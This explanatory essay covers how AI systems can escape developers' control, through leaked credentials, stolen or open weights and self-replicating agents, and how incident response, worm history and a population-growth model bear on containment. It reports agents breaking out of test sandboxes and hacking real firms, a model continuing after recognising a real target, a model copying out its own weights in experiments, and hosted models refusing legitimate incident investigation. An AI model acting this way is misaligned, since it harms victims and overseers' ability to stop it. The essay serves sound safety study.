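# AI systems outside their developers' control: how an escape differs from a software leak, and what containment can mean after deployment

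## What an AI system consists of and which parts can leave its developer

An AI system such as a chatbot or a coding assistant is a set of files and programs spread over several computers. Its developer, the company that trained it, usually controls the most important of those computers and can turn the system off. Developers can lose that control, and sometimes they give it up on purpose. A system under test may act on machines that its testers meant to keep out of reach. Someone may steal the passwords that give access to the system. A thief may copy the file that holds the trained model, or the developer may publish that file for anyone to download. A copy may also end up running on a stranger's machine with nobody in charge of it.

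News reports tend to call any of these an escape. Researchers, companies and lawmakers disagree about whether these are one kind of event or several. They also disagree about what containment (any means of limiting where a system runs, what it can do or how far its effects spread) can mean in each case. Answering either question usefully requires knowing which part of the system got out.

### The parts

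Training a language model produces a very long list of numbers, called weights, which the developer keeps in a file. According to *AgenTEE* (2026), a paper on running agents securely on small devices, the weights "encode the model's learned capabilities and behavior". Anyone who has the file can run the model.

The file does nothing by itself. Running a trained model to get outputs is called inference, and an inference server is a computer with enough specialised chips to hold the weights. The server loads the weights and calculates Larch's reply to each piece of text it receives. Larch is a hosted model if it runs only on machines that its developer or a contracted provider controls, and customers reach it over a network.

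So far Larch can only return text. To act, it needs a harness, also called a scaffold. *SIA* (2026), a paper on agents that improve themselves, defines the harness as every part of an agent that is fixed code rather than model output. This includes the standing instructions that frame the task and the code that passes the model's requests to the right tool. NIST, the US standards agency, divides agent systems in much the same way. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus scaffolding software that gives it tools.

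Suppose a customer asks Larch to fix a bug in a program. The harness sends the request to the inference server along with a list of available tools. Larch's reply contains a command, such as one to open a file. The harness extracts the command, has a computer run it, and sends the result back to Larch as more text. This repeats, perhaps hundreds of times, until Larch replies that the job is done. When Larch runs in a loop like this, it is called an agent.

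The execution machine, a separate part of the system, is the computer that carries out the commands. Careful operators make it a sandbox, an environment meant to keep a program from reaching anything outside it. The remaining part is the credentials that connect the others: passwords, login tokens and API keys. An API key is a string of characters that a program sends to a service to show that it is allowed to use the service. Some keys let a harness call Larch's inference server, and others let the agent into a customer's database or code repository.

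### Where the parts run

An AI agent usually runs on more than one computer, so the common phrase "the machine the AI is running on" causes confusion. Buck Shlegeris's *A basic systems architecture for AI agents* (2024) argues that the inference server, the harness and the execution machine will almost surely be logically different computers, and probably physically different ones too. In its example, an agent built on Anthropic's model Claude runs commands on a laptop, while Claude's weights are in Anthropic's datacentre, which the laptop can't access. If the agent tried to steal its own weights, it would start from the same position as any outside hacker.

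Working systems follow this pattern. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a testing framework called Inspect. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends commands into it, while the model runs in a third location. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a similar design, which its engineers adopted after first putting the harness, the session log and the sandbox in one container, a sealed-off software environment. Code written by Claude then ran alongside the credentials, so an attacker who slipped malicious instructions into something Claude read could reach the credentials just by getting Claude to look around its own environment. The engineers moved the harness out of the container and the credentials to places the sandbox cannot reach.

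Other set-ups keep these parts less separate. Shlegeris later added that the three-machine picture fits agents in the cloud better than agents that people run on their own computers, where the harness and the commands run on the same machine. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (2026), a survey of existing projects, found that some harnesses run tools directly on the host with light checks, such as asking the user to confirm. Every surveyed project that isolated its agents in containers also had a policy engine (software that checks actions against rules), but only 23% of the others did.

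Even when an agent runs commands on a badly protected laptop, a hosted model's weights are stored elsewhere. The weights are on the same machine as the agent's commands mainly when someone runs a downloaded model at home or when a developer gives an agent weights to work on for AI research. Otherwise, an agent that got out of its sandbox would still have to obtain the weights separately.

### (a) Actions get out and the weights stay

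Larch's developer is testing it on hacking exercises in a sandbox, and the agent finds a way onto the internet. Its commands now reach other people's servers, but Larch itself has not moved. Every new command still comes from the same inference server and passes through the same harness, so the developer can stop the agent by shutting down either one. OpenAI was in this position in July 2026, when its agents left their test containers and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. It could respond by locking down the weights and halting inference on the main model involved.

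Often, any of several companies can shut down an agent. A commenter on Shlegeris's post, who works at a startup that builds agents, described renting inference servers from one firm and execution machines from another. Any of the three companies could stop such an agent.

Stopping Larch does not undo what it did, such as deleting files or copying passwords. A small program that the agent left on someone's server will keep running, without a model to send it new orders, until the server's owner finds and removes it. The developer's ability to stop Larch also depends on monitoring, because nobody shuts down a test that seems to be going normally.

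### (b) The harness and valid credentials get out

Suppose that a copy of Larch's harness is running on an outside machine with a working key to Larch's inference server. The key matters far more than the harness, which is ordinary software that a competent programmer could replace. A request with a valid key looks much like one from the customer who owns the key, and the server answers it. Anthropic's engineers were worried that an attacker with the right tokens could start new, unrestricted sessions this way and delegate work to them.

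Criminals already run businesses that resell stolen access to hosted AI services. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a group that collected exposed customer credentials from public sources, used them to get into such services, altered what the services would do and resold the access. Unit 42, the threat-research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, has responded to cases in which thieves connected stolen keys to a resale service within minutes and ran up nearly a million dollars in charges before anyone stopped them.

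Some malicious programs contain an API key. Google analysed one, PROMPTFLUX, that was written to request new code from Google's Gemini model to help it evade antivirus software. It seemed to be still in development and could not yet compromise a victim's device. SentinelOne's *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild* reports a year-long search of VirusTotal, a service where people upload suspicious files, that found more than 6,000 different API keys in about 7,000 samples. Most of those samples were accidental leaks with no malicious purpose, according to Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*.

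In this case, the provider of the hosted model can still cut off access to it. If Larch's developer cancels the key, the harness on the outside machine keeps sending requests but gets no useful answer. Google disabled the assets connected with PROMPTFLUX. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* reports that some AI providers automatically log out customers whose accounts show signs of hijacking and remove their stored payment cards. Microsoft also obtained a court order that let it seize a website the group depended on.

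The hard part is noticing that a key has been stolen. Many providers bill in cycles and set no default limit on use, so the victim may not learn of the theft until the invoice arrives. A thief with several stolen keys can switch to another when one is cut off. A harness can also use more than one model, and the resale services that Unit 42 studied route requests among several. Even if Larch's developer cut off every stolen key, the same harness could call a competitor's model, which Larch's developer does not control.

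In Microsoft's and Unit 42's cases, people stole the keys. An agent that had left its sandbox and found a key could use it in the same way, and would then keep running after the original test ended, until someone cancelled the key. An AI could also escape its developer's control without any file leaving the datacentre. Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* gives the example of an AI that hacks its own datacentre and runs itself there while hiding this from its creators. The developer owns the power supply but does not know that there is anything to turn off.

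### (c) The weights get out

A stolen key gives access to Larch's answers but not to its weights, which are Larch itself. The answers still have some value for copying, and Unit 42 warns that states could use resold access to train their own models.

Outsiders or employees can steal a model's weights. Weights can also leak, as happened in 2023 when someone posted online the weights of LLaMA, which Meta had meant for approved researchers. An agent could in principle copy its own weights out, which researchers call self-exfiltration. The developer can also publish the weights in an open-weight release, which lets anyone download them, normally under a licence. People then train the model further or undo parts of its training. A modified copy that someone other than the developer keeps and distributes is called a fork.

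Larch's developer can no longer switch Larch off after any of these. Closing its own inference servers would cut off its customers but leave every outside copy running. *Linkpost for Jan Leike on self exfiltration* quotes a rule of thumb from Leike, an alignment researcher, that you control the model if it is running on your servers. If it is on someone else's, Leike pointed out, you can contact the owners, but they may be unresponsive or unwilling to help. Leike also thought the loss of control was probably impossible to reverse, because copies and backups are easy to make and hard to find.

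The developer also loses any protections it ran on its own servers. The file does not include request filters, monitoring or the power to ban an account.

Whoever operates the machine can still stop the copy running on it. Each copy runs only because someone found the hardware, loaded the weights and started the program. A thief has no reason to stop a copy at the developer's request. A hospital or university that runs an open-weight Larch on its own servers may have better control over its copy than it would over a hosted service.

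### (d) A copy runs elsewhere and sustains itself

In this case there isn't even a human operator. A Larch agent copies its weights and a harness to an outside server and starts them, which is self-replication. If the copy then keeps running without human help, obtains its own money or computing power, makes further copies and resists attempts to shut it down, researchers call this rogue replication. It requires all the parts listed above at once: the weights, a machine powerful enough to run them, a harness that keeps the loop going without human prompts, and credentials or funds to keep access to the machine.

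Once a copy is running outside the developer's control, only the owner of the hardware can still shut it down. That owner might be a cloud company that believes it has an ordinary paying customer, or a business that does not know someone has broken into its servers. Either can wipe the disk or cut the power once it finds out, but this stops only one copy. Others may meanwhile be starting in countries whose authorities have little interest in cooperating.

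How close this is remains in dispute. In 2026 the safety group Palisade Research reported that AI models could copy themselves onto other machines without human help. Landymore's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes the group's director, Jeffrey Ladish, warning that soon no one would be able to stop a rogue AI, because it could copy itself onto thousands of computers. That is a forecast, and copying is only the first step towards it. A copy would also have to sustain itself, and it would fail if it could not pay for its server or if the server's owner noticed it within a day.

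If Larch were an open-weight model, an agent could get this far without stealing anything, by downloading the weights like anyone else. An agent might also keep running on a steady supply of stolen keys without ever copying the weights, but Larch's developer would still be answering its requests and could stop.

### Breaches, leaks and escapes

Two older terms, "data breach" and "software leak", are alternatives to "escape" for describing these events. A data breach is a security failure that exposes, alters or destroys information. A software leak is the unauthorised release of a program's code or files, for example when an employee posts a company's source code online. Stolen weights fit both definitions fairly well, but an open-weight release fits neither because the developer intended it. When a Larch agent leaves its sandbox and reads another company's customer records, that company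 has suffered a data breach, but Larch's developer may not have lost any files.

Writers use "escape" to mean different things. In *"The AI Escaped" Is Four Different Stories*, Miner (2026) sorted the year's headlines by what had gone wrong. In one story, the agent found a hole in its containment. In another, people had left an internet connection open by mistake. In a third, a trusted program outside the sandbox ran something the agent had written inside it. This sorting is sensible for Miner's audience of school technology offices, which need to know what to fix. Redwood Research's term "rogue deployment" covers any running copy of a model that lacks the developer's safety measures, whether a human stole the copy or an AI set it up for itself.

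Sorting by what got out has a different use, showing who can still stop the system. For that purpose, an escape is an AI system acting or running outside the limits its operator set. If a thief copies Larch's weights to a disk and leaves the disk in a drawer, the weights have leaked, but the system has not escaped until someone runs the file.

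## The view that an escape is an ordinary security failure

Many security specialists regard the AI escapes of 2026 as familiar break-ins. In their view, a company ran hacking software in a test environment that it had not sealed properly, and the software reached other people's computers. They therefore favor the remedy that security teams already use against intruders.

Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, saw the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face as an ordinary security failure. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, he said that the AI had "not gone rogue". OpenAI had asked it to solve a set of hacking problems, and it looked for a way to cheat. Woodward was struck by how it combined several weaknesses and carried on into a live system, though he did not think it had invented a new method of hacking. He called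 letting it get that far "probably slightly reckless".

Others blame OpenAI more bluntly. The computer scientist Cal Newport pointed out that systems built for this benchmark are designed to get round internet restrictions and break into servers. He saw OpenAI's "sloppiness" as the real issue. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) counted Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, among the experts who think OpenAI is wrongly blaming the technology. *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* (Underhill, 2026) quotes Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress, who found the "rogue AI narrative" overblown. The agents relied partly on exposed access tokens, and Bernstein noted that human attackers exploit the same lapses every day.

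Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, disagrees with part of this view. He told Scientific American that "rogue" is a fair word for behaviour so far from what OpenAI intended, even if the model had no malicious goals of its own. Hacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to finish the task, so the system was not simply following instructions.

A security team can respond without settling that dispute. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the NIST guide to handling intrusions, takes its definition of an incident from a 2014 US law. The definition covers violations of security policy and any occurrence that, without lawful authority, endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or of a computer system. It doesn't depend on what caused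 the event or why, so an agent that enters another firm's servers has caused an incident whether or not it followed its instructions.

### The argument from faulty test environments

Some who hold this view go further and claim that the agents got out because people had set up the tests badly. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) makes this argument about Claude models that broke into the systems of three real organisations during hacking exercises. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. Such exercises often include realistic details, so a realistic-looking company was not clear evidence that Claude had left the exercise. Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment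 failure".

Anthropic's figures give this view some support. The company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found that six had led to break-ins. The remedies it lists are also ordinary: checking every internet connection before a test, watching the logs as it runs, and telling the model which systems it may attack. Companies give the same kind of list to human testers they hire to attack their networks.

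OpenAI's case fits this view less well, because its agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in a service that supplied software to the sandbox, rather than finding an open connection. Critics still fault the set-up. Joshua Saxe, co-founder of the start-up Abundant Security, told Scientific American that OpenAI should probably have cut the test environment off from the outside world completely, though he did not know its details. Stephen Casper of Harvard was surprised to learn that OpenAI started monitoring an agent's whole sequence of actions only after the incident. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the agents' access to the software service was "entirely unnecessary". The research firm Forrester blamed a combination of choices by OpenAI, which had reduced the model's tendency to refuse hacking tasks and then relied on the sandbox to contain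 a model that it was pushing to defeat obstacles.

A badly configured network can explain how an agent reached the internet, but it explains less well what the agent did once it had evidence that its targets were real. In four of Anthropic's runs, the written reasoning of Claude Opus 4.7 showed that it had recognised a real company's system. It continued in all four, and in two of them it decided that the company must be part of the exercise anyway. In a different incident, a newer research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic warns that this was not a controlled comparison, but network settings alone would not account for the difference.

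Two further facts count against misconfiguration as the whole explanation. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI called its models' actions misaligned and the incident a "warning shot". According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online in a separate test in which UK AISI had deliberately given it internet access.

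But the view that escapes are ordinary security failures doesn't depend on the agents being blameless. Companies have always had employees and contractors who exceed their instructions, and they limit these people's access without first establishing their motives. Forrester quotes Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, as saying that an agent drifting from its operator's intent can't be told apart from an insider attack.

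### How the standard response works against an escape

Nelson and colleagues say that after a breach an organisation should detect the incident, contain it, remove whatever the attacker left behind, restore its systems and notify the people affected. For example, staff might notice odd logins, isolate the affected machines, revoke stolen credentials, patch the flaw and tell customers. Some of these steps overlap.

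According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), in July the company closed the flaw, removed the intruder's foothold, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the affected credentials and reported the attack to the police. It published that account on 16 July, before it knew whose agents had attacked it or which model they used.

OpenAI's clean-up also looked conventional at first. On 20 July its staff disabled 311 software repositories that the agents had used to pass messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that they had created. But OpenAI could switch off the attacker, which the victim of a human intruder cannot do. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work involving that family of research models, except for one little-used version that it found and stopped six days later. An escape in which only an agent's actions get out can therefore be easier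 to end than an ordinary intrusion, as long as the developer knows about it.

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. It did not find evidence that its own agents might be responsible until 20 July. Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed for longer. The earliest dated from April, and Anthropic found them in late July. The two victims it managed to reach had detected nothing. These were serious failures of detection, but better monitoring would address them, as it would for a human intruder.

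The response works much less well once someone has copied the weights, for instance if a thief has put the weights of Larch, the example model, on a private server.

**Detection** helps if it comes early. Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to monitor their networks for data leaving without permission, and a model's weights are a very large file, which may make their transfer easier to notice. After the theft, Larch's developer cannot monitor the thief's server and may learn that the copy is running only when someone else comes across it.

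**Isolation** protects the developer's remaining machines. It can disconnect the server that the thief broke into, but this has no effect on the copy.

An escaped AI system resembles stolen customer records in that a company cannot call back either one. Companies respond to data theft by cancelling payment cards and resetting passwords, which makes the stolen data less useful.

**Revoking credentials** does not affect the copy, which needs no key from the developer to run. After its July incident, OpenAI moved the research model's weights into restricted storage and began changing the keys that protect them. This would protect the files OpenAI held, but it would not stop a thief who already had a readable copy from using it. A company cannot revoke other stolen information either, such as a chemical formula or a patient's medical history.

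**Patching** still closes the hole the thief used. It also protects possible victims, since the stolen Larch cannot exploit a flaw they have repaired. But if the developer discovers that Larch readily helps with some dangerous task and trains a safer version, the thief has no reason to install it.

Notifying people is still worthwhile, whether or not the law requires it, but they can do less with the warning. Hugging Face could advise its users to replace their access tokens. Someone who hears that a thief has Larch has no comparable step to take, although cloud companies could watch for customers running it.

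The standard response to stolen weights therefore helps prevent the next theft and protect possible victims, but it does not stop the stolen copy. Someone who thinks escapes are ordinary security failures can accept this and point out that, since the 1980s, computer security has dealt with programs that nobody could recall once they had spread.

### Worms that nobody could recall

Spafford's *A Failure to Learn from the Past* defines a worm as a program that can run independently and spread a fully working version of itself to other machines. Researchers at Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto built worms in the late 1970s to do useful work across a network.

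The first worm to cause widespread trouble appeared on the evening of 2 November 1988, when Robert Tappan Morris, a student at Cornell University, released a program that spread by exploiting flaws in common Unix software and guessing passwords. According to the security company Radware, Morris said he had wanted to gauge the size of the network, and the damage was unintended. Part of the trouble came from a design choice that made the worm, one time in seven, reinfect a machine that already had a copy. Copies piled up until some computers could do nothing else. Spafford gives estimates of 3,000 to 6,000 affected machines, or 5% to 10% of the internet then.

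By five the next morning, a group at Berkeley had published interim steps to halt the spread, and by nine that evening it had posted repairs for all the flaws involved. Some administrators had disconnected their machines to protect them, which delayed the repairs because they were distributed over the same network. Even so, the disruption lasted only days.

Conficker, a worm that attacked Microsoft Windows, lasted far longer. It appeared in November 2008, about a month after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it used. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study paid for by the US Department of Homeland Security, cites an estimate that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009. Millions more ran counterfeit copies of Windows that could not get it.

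To receive orders from Conficker's author, each infected machine generated a list of 250 internet addresses a day and tried to contact them. The author only had to register one of the addresses in advance. Microsoft, security researchers and the organisations that manage internet addresses formed a working group to register or block the addresses first. The author responded with a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day, which forced the group to coordinate with more than 100 countries within three weeks. The group largely succeeded. The Rendon Group reports that the working group's members considered keeping the author from controlling the machines their greatest success, and failing to clean those machines their greatest failure.

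The worm remained on many machines after its author lost control of it. Dark Reading (2012) reported that about 6.5 million machines were infected when the group cut off the author, and that 1.7 million still were at the end of 2011. The worm was still spreading, mainly through weak or stolen passwords. SecurityWeek gave a higher figure for 2011, at least four million, but it counted internet addresses, and one machine can use several over time. Seven years after the outbreak, about a million computers still had the worm, according to CIO's *Cleaning up botnets takes years, if ever, to complete*, although many countries had set up programmes to remove it.

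Software was already spreading beyond its author's wishes in 1988, and by 2011 the Conficker worm was spreading with no one in command of it. An AI that copied itself between machines would not be the first program to spread in either way. Conficker also shows that defenders can remove much of the danger without removing the copies, because an infected machine that receives no orders does less harm.

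That success depended on a weakness that an AI copy might not have. Machines infected with Conficker had to contact someone for new instructions, and the working group blocked them from doing so. A stolen harness that calls a hosted model has the same weakness, but a copy that includes the weights does not, because it can compute its next step on the machine where it runs. But Conficker could run unnoticed on an ordinary office computer, while a large model needs expensive hardware whose owner is more likely to notice.

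### The leak of Claude Code

A mistake at Anthropic in March 2026 caused an ordinary software leak at an AI company. Customers who use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, install a program called a harness. Anthropic distributes this program through npm, a public library of software packages, in a form that is hard for people to read. Version 2.1.88 accidentally included a file that let anyone reconstruct the readable source code. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026), the security researcher Chaofan Shou noticed it on 31 March and posted the discovery on X.

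The Hacker News (2026) reported that the leak contained nearly 2,000 files and more than 512,000 lines of code. Anthropic confirmed the leak the same day, called it "human error, not a security breach", and said that it had exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. Anthropic withdrew the package, but *Inside Claude Code* reports that people had already copied the code more than 40,000 times on the code-sharing site GitHub.

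The leaked code included the agent's architecture, its connections to tools and the logic it uses to carry out tasks, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Competitors can study the design, attackers can search it for weaknesses, and programmers can adapt the code to work with a different model. But the leak did not include Claude's weights, so a copy of the code still needs a valid account or key to get Claude's answers.

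The leak supports the ordinary-failure view about causes. A packaging mistake can be explained without any theory of AI, and the same sort of mistake could expose a file of weights. Exposing weights would have different consequences, though, because in the Claude Code leak Anthropic lost control of the source within hours but kept control of Claude itself.

### Attackers that find new routes

The main objection to the comparison with worms is that a worm follows a fixed program. The Morris worm could infect only two families of computer and could not learn to infect others. Conficker improved through five versions, but its human author had to write each one, which gave defenders weeks to prepare.

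An agent can change its approach during a single attack. In early July, OpenAI blocked a route that its agents had used to gain extra access and rebuilt the affected service. By 8 July, according to OpenAI's timeline, the agents had found another way onto the internet. They went from one compromised part of Hugging Face's system to full administrative access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. Even Bernstein, who thinks the tactics were old, called the speed "a massive shift in offensive capabilities". OpenAI took a similar position in its technical report, writing that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions", but that companies should stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs constant human direction.

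The usual reply is that defenders can use adaptive tools too. At Hugging Face, language models helped to sort security alerts and flagged the break-in. The company then had AI agents analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attackers, which took hours when it would usually take days. The hosted models that Hugging Face tried first refused the work because their safety filters could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out, so the company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines.

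This is good evidence that a well-staffed company can keep up with an attacking agent, though Hugging Face caught the intruder only after it had taken credentials and some internal data. It is weaker evidence that others can, because Conficker survived for years on machines whose owners had not installed a free patch, and owners who neglect patches are unlikely to run an AI system that hunts for intruders.

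## The view that an escaped system differs because it acts

Some people think AI escapes differ in kind from leaks because an escaped agent acts by itself. With a stolen customer database, a person has to take every step, such as opening it, selling it or using it for fraud, which may happen years later. An agent that has left its test environment, they argue, is already acting and works out its next step from whatever it finds. They can agree that a badly sealed network let the agent out, because their claim is about what happens afterwards.

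Anthropic's chief executive has put this view about as strongly as anyone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the agents behind the Hugging Face break-in essentially acted as a "fanatically devoted collective" and attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei argued that a more capable swarm with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe, and that within six to twelve months one might be able to take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, reported that some security experts doubt this is feasible. The forecast can't be checked until 2027, but the general argument doesn't depend on it, since an agent could be hard to stop on a much smaller scale.

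### The rogue replication threat model

A threat model describes how a harm could happen, so that testers know what to look for. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* in November 2024. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), which reports Palisade Research's copying experiment, METR defined agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. METR already had a related model called autonomous replication and adaptation. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) groups this model with similar schemes from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all of which treat self-replication as a core capability.

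To start the process, an agent running on Larch could copy out Larch's weights. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) points out that it could also use stolen API keys or an open-weight model. In Palisade's experiment, some agents told to copy a model from the machine they were on noticed that it was publicly available and downloaded it from Hugging Face instead. A population started by an agent running on Larch might therefore contain no copies of Larch.

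An escaped system would also need money. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), a paper on whether agents could support themselves, gives the basic condition that expected revenue has to cover the cost of inference, storage and transaction fees. An agent might do paid work online or trade in financial markets. Without a legal identity, it would have trouble opening a bank account, so it would depend on suppliers that accept cryptocurrency.

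The agent can rent computers if it has money, but it needs hardly any if it can seize them instead. For *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built an experimental worm that used an open-weight model to plan its attacks, and released it on a closed test network. The worm ran its model on the machines it had taken over, so each infection cost the attacker nothing. Criminals already hijack other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency, which Crawley and Tanaka cite as a precedent.

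The agent then spreads. Copying a file is not enough for this, because Crawley and Tanaka count a new member of the population only when it is running and can help to add others. Finally, the copies have to avoid shutdown. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that shutting down servers stops working once an AI can replicate reliably, and that copies which hide better or earn more will gradually replace the rest. This replacement requires differences between copies, which identical weights don't supply. The differences would have to come from changes to the copies' instructions, stored notes or harnesses, or from further training.

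*The AI Risk Spectrum* cites a METR estimate that autonomous replication requires the ability to complete tasks that take weeks. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, succeeded half the time on software tasks of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Air and colleagues cite a later METR finding that the length of task models complete half the time doubles roughly every four months. If that pace has held since GPT-5, the figure for December 2026 would be about 36 hours, or most of a working week. METR's replication estimate is for an agent that manages everything alone, and replication would be easier if a person started the process and paid the first bills.

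Two leading developers have given replication less weight in their safety rules. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic once treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards, downgraded it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from those triggers in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer affects whether a model can be released.

### The argument in premises

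Put formally, the argument runs like this:

1. An escaped system chooses its own next step.
2. It can respond to countermeasures.
3. Defenders must stop every copy.
4. So the incident has no natural end.

"Chooses" need only mean that the model computes its next command from the result of the last one. Guan and colleagues contrast the fixed "encoded logic" of an ordinary worm with the "generated logic" of theirs, which produced a plan for each machine and revised it after a failure. The difference is real, but it is one of degree. Their model was small and needed a harness that divided the work into phases and supplied technical information at the right moment. In Palisade's experiment, the prompt named the target, and the agent worked out how to get in and set up the copy. A useful measure is how many situations a system can handle that its author did not foresee. By that measure, the Morris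 worm scores very low and current agents score much higher, though still within limits that someone else set.

The ability to respond to countermeasures also comes in degrees. According to Guan and colleagues, patching a fixed set of flaws was enough to interrupt the spread of every earlier worm. Their own worm could read published security advisories, so it was able to use three flaws that became public only after its model was trained. Defenders can't easily avoid this, because owners need the same advisories to know what to repair.

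OpenAI's agents also regained internet access within days of a repair, but this is weaker evidence of adaptation than it appears, because OpenAI had restarted the tests after rebuilding the service and so supplied the agents that found the new route. An escaped agent would have nobody to restart it, and a hosted model cannot adapt once its developer halts inference.

Whether defenders must stop every copy depends first on where the model runs. Air and colleagues write that once an agent starts replicating outside its original infrastructure there is "no single off switch". That is true when copies carry their own weights, but not when they all call one hosted model, because cutting off access to that model would stop them all. Guan and colleagues' worm fell in between. It had no central point of control, but infected devices too weak to run a model sent their requests to infected machines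 with better chips. Cleaning one of the stronger machines would leave the devices that relied on it without a model.

A more awkward problem with this premise is that it is also true of leaked data. The difference, if there is one, must be that an overlooked agent can rebuild the whole population, while a database copy that is missed stays one copy. Whether an agent can do this depends partly on arithmetic.

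### When a population of agents grows or dies out

Crawley and Tanaka borrow a model from ecology. Suppose that there are N active agents and that each tries, on its own, to add more. An attempt lasts a time τ on average and succeeds with probability q. A success adds κ agents on average. Over the same period the population loses a fraction μ of its members, because owners shut them down, say, or their money runs out. The population then changes at the rate

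τ dN/dt = N(κq − μ).

The population of agents grows if q, each agent's chance of success in a given period, is greater than μ/κ, where μ is the fraction of agents lost per period and κ is the number of agents each success adds. It shrinks if q is smaller. For example, if a fifth of the agents disappear in each period and each success adds one, the population grows only if each agent has a better than one-in-five chance of success. This threshold doesn't depend on the number of agents, because additions and losses both rise in proportion to it.

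Cooperation changes this. If the agents pool their work on a joint attempt, the chance of success rises with their number:

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^(−β).

Here p₀ is the success rate that testers measured in a group of N₀ agents, and β expresses how much extra agents help. The population grows once p(N) passes μ/κ, which happens at a critical size of

N₀ × [(1 − p₀)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β).

In Crawley and Tanaka's illustration, a group of 16 agents succeeds 10% of the time, and the population needs a 20% success rate to hold steady. β is 0.035, which means that doubling the group cuts the chance of failure by only about 2%. The critical size is then about 463 agents. A laboratory that tested 16 agents would see the population die out, although 500 of the same agents would multiply.

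These numbers are invented, and Crawley and Tanaka leave open whether any real population is near such a threshold. They also assume that computers and credentials never run short, and that an agent's risk of being caught doesn't depend on how many others there are. A large population would probably attract more attention, which would raise μ and could stop the growth.

In the model, however, defenders need to stop every copy only if a single survivor could multiply faster than its copies are lost. If agents can succeed only in sufficient numbers, defenders can cut the population below its critical size and expect the rest to dwindle, though those agents could still do damage in the meantime. "No natural end" is therefore true only of some escapes. The phrase arguably fits a stolen file better, since a file costs almost nothing to keep, whereas an agent that can't pay for its server or stay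 hidden on someone else's will stop running even if nobody hunts for it.

### Acting and having aims

Discussions of rogue AI often fail to separate two claims. The first is that the system acts, meaning that it takes steps that affect the world and chooses them based on what has happened so far. The second is that it has its own aims, meaning goals that nobody gave it and that persist when its task changes or ends. A chess program acts within its game because it responds to its opponent's moves, but it has no aims beyond the game.

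Most of the argument above needs only the claim that an escaped system acts. If a criminal deliberately releases a self-replicating agent, the criminal supplies the aim, but the copies still choose their steps, adapt and multiply. Air and colleagues discuss this case separately from that of an agent that sets out by itself. In one of Palisade's trials, researchers gave a single prompt to an agent on the first machine. The agent passed that text, which contained the aim, to its copy, and the copy passed it on in turn.

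Definitions of the danger also tend to leave out the system's aims. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines rogue replication as a self-sustaining population that outlives the task it was deployed for and runs without anyone's authorisation. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, from the US research organisation RAND, defines loss of control as a failure of human oversight to constrain a system adequately, and the unintended consequences that follow. In one of its crisis exercises, RAND asked participants to advise the President on how to respond to uncontrolled agents that were spreading through the world's digital infrastructure "without known motives".

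Aims matter more for whether an escape happens at all. An agent with no aim beyond its task has less reason to leave, and may stop when the task is done. Air and colleagues call this question propensity and treat it separately from capability. The evidence they cite on it is mixed. UK AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests by late 2025, although models had become far more capable of it. But in 2024 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and colleagues found that, under particular conditions, Claude 3 Opus copied out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials after they had trained it on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. Without that training the rate was 0.5%. So a model can behave as if it had an aim of its own, at least when researchers arrange the circumstances.

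A set task is also hard to separate from an independent aim. An agent does better at any long task if it keeps running and controls more resources, and it could resist shutdown for that reason alone. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* similarly explains that a model might start an unauthorised copy of itself inside an AI company because developers reward models for solving problems by whatever means they can find, or for appearing to.

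### The objection that the agents did what they were told

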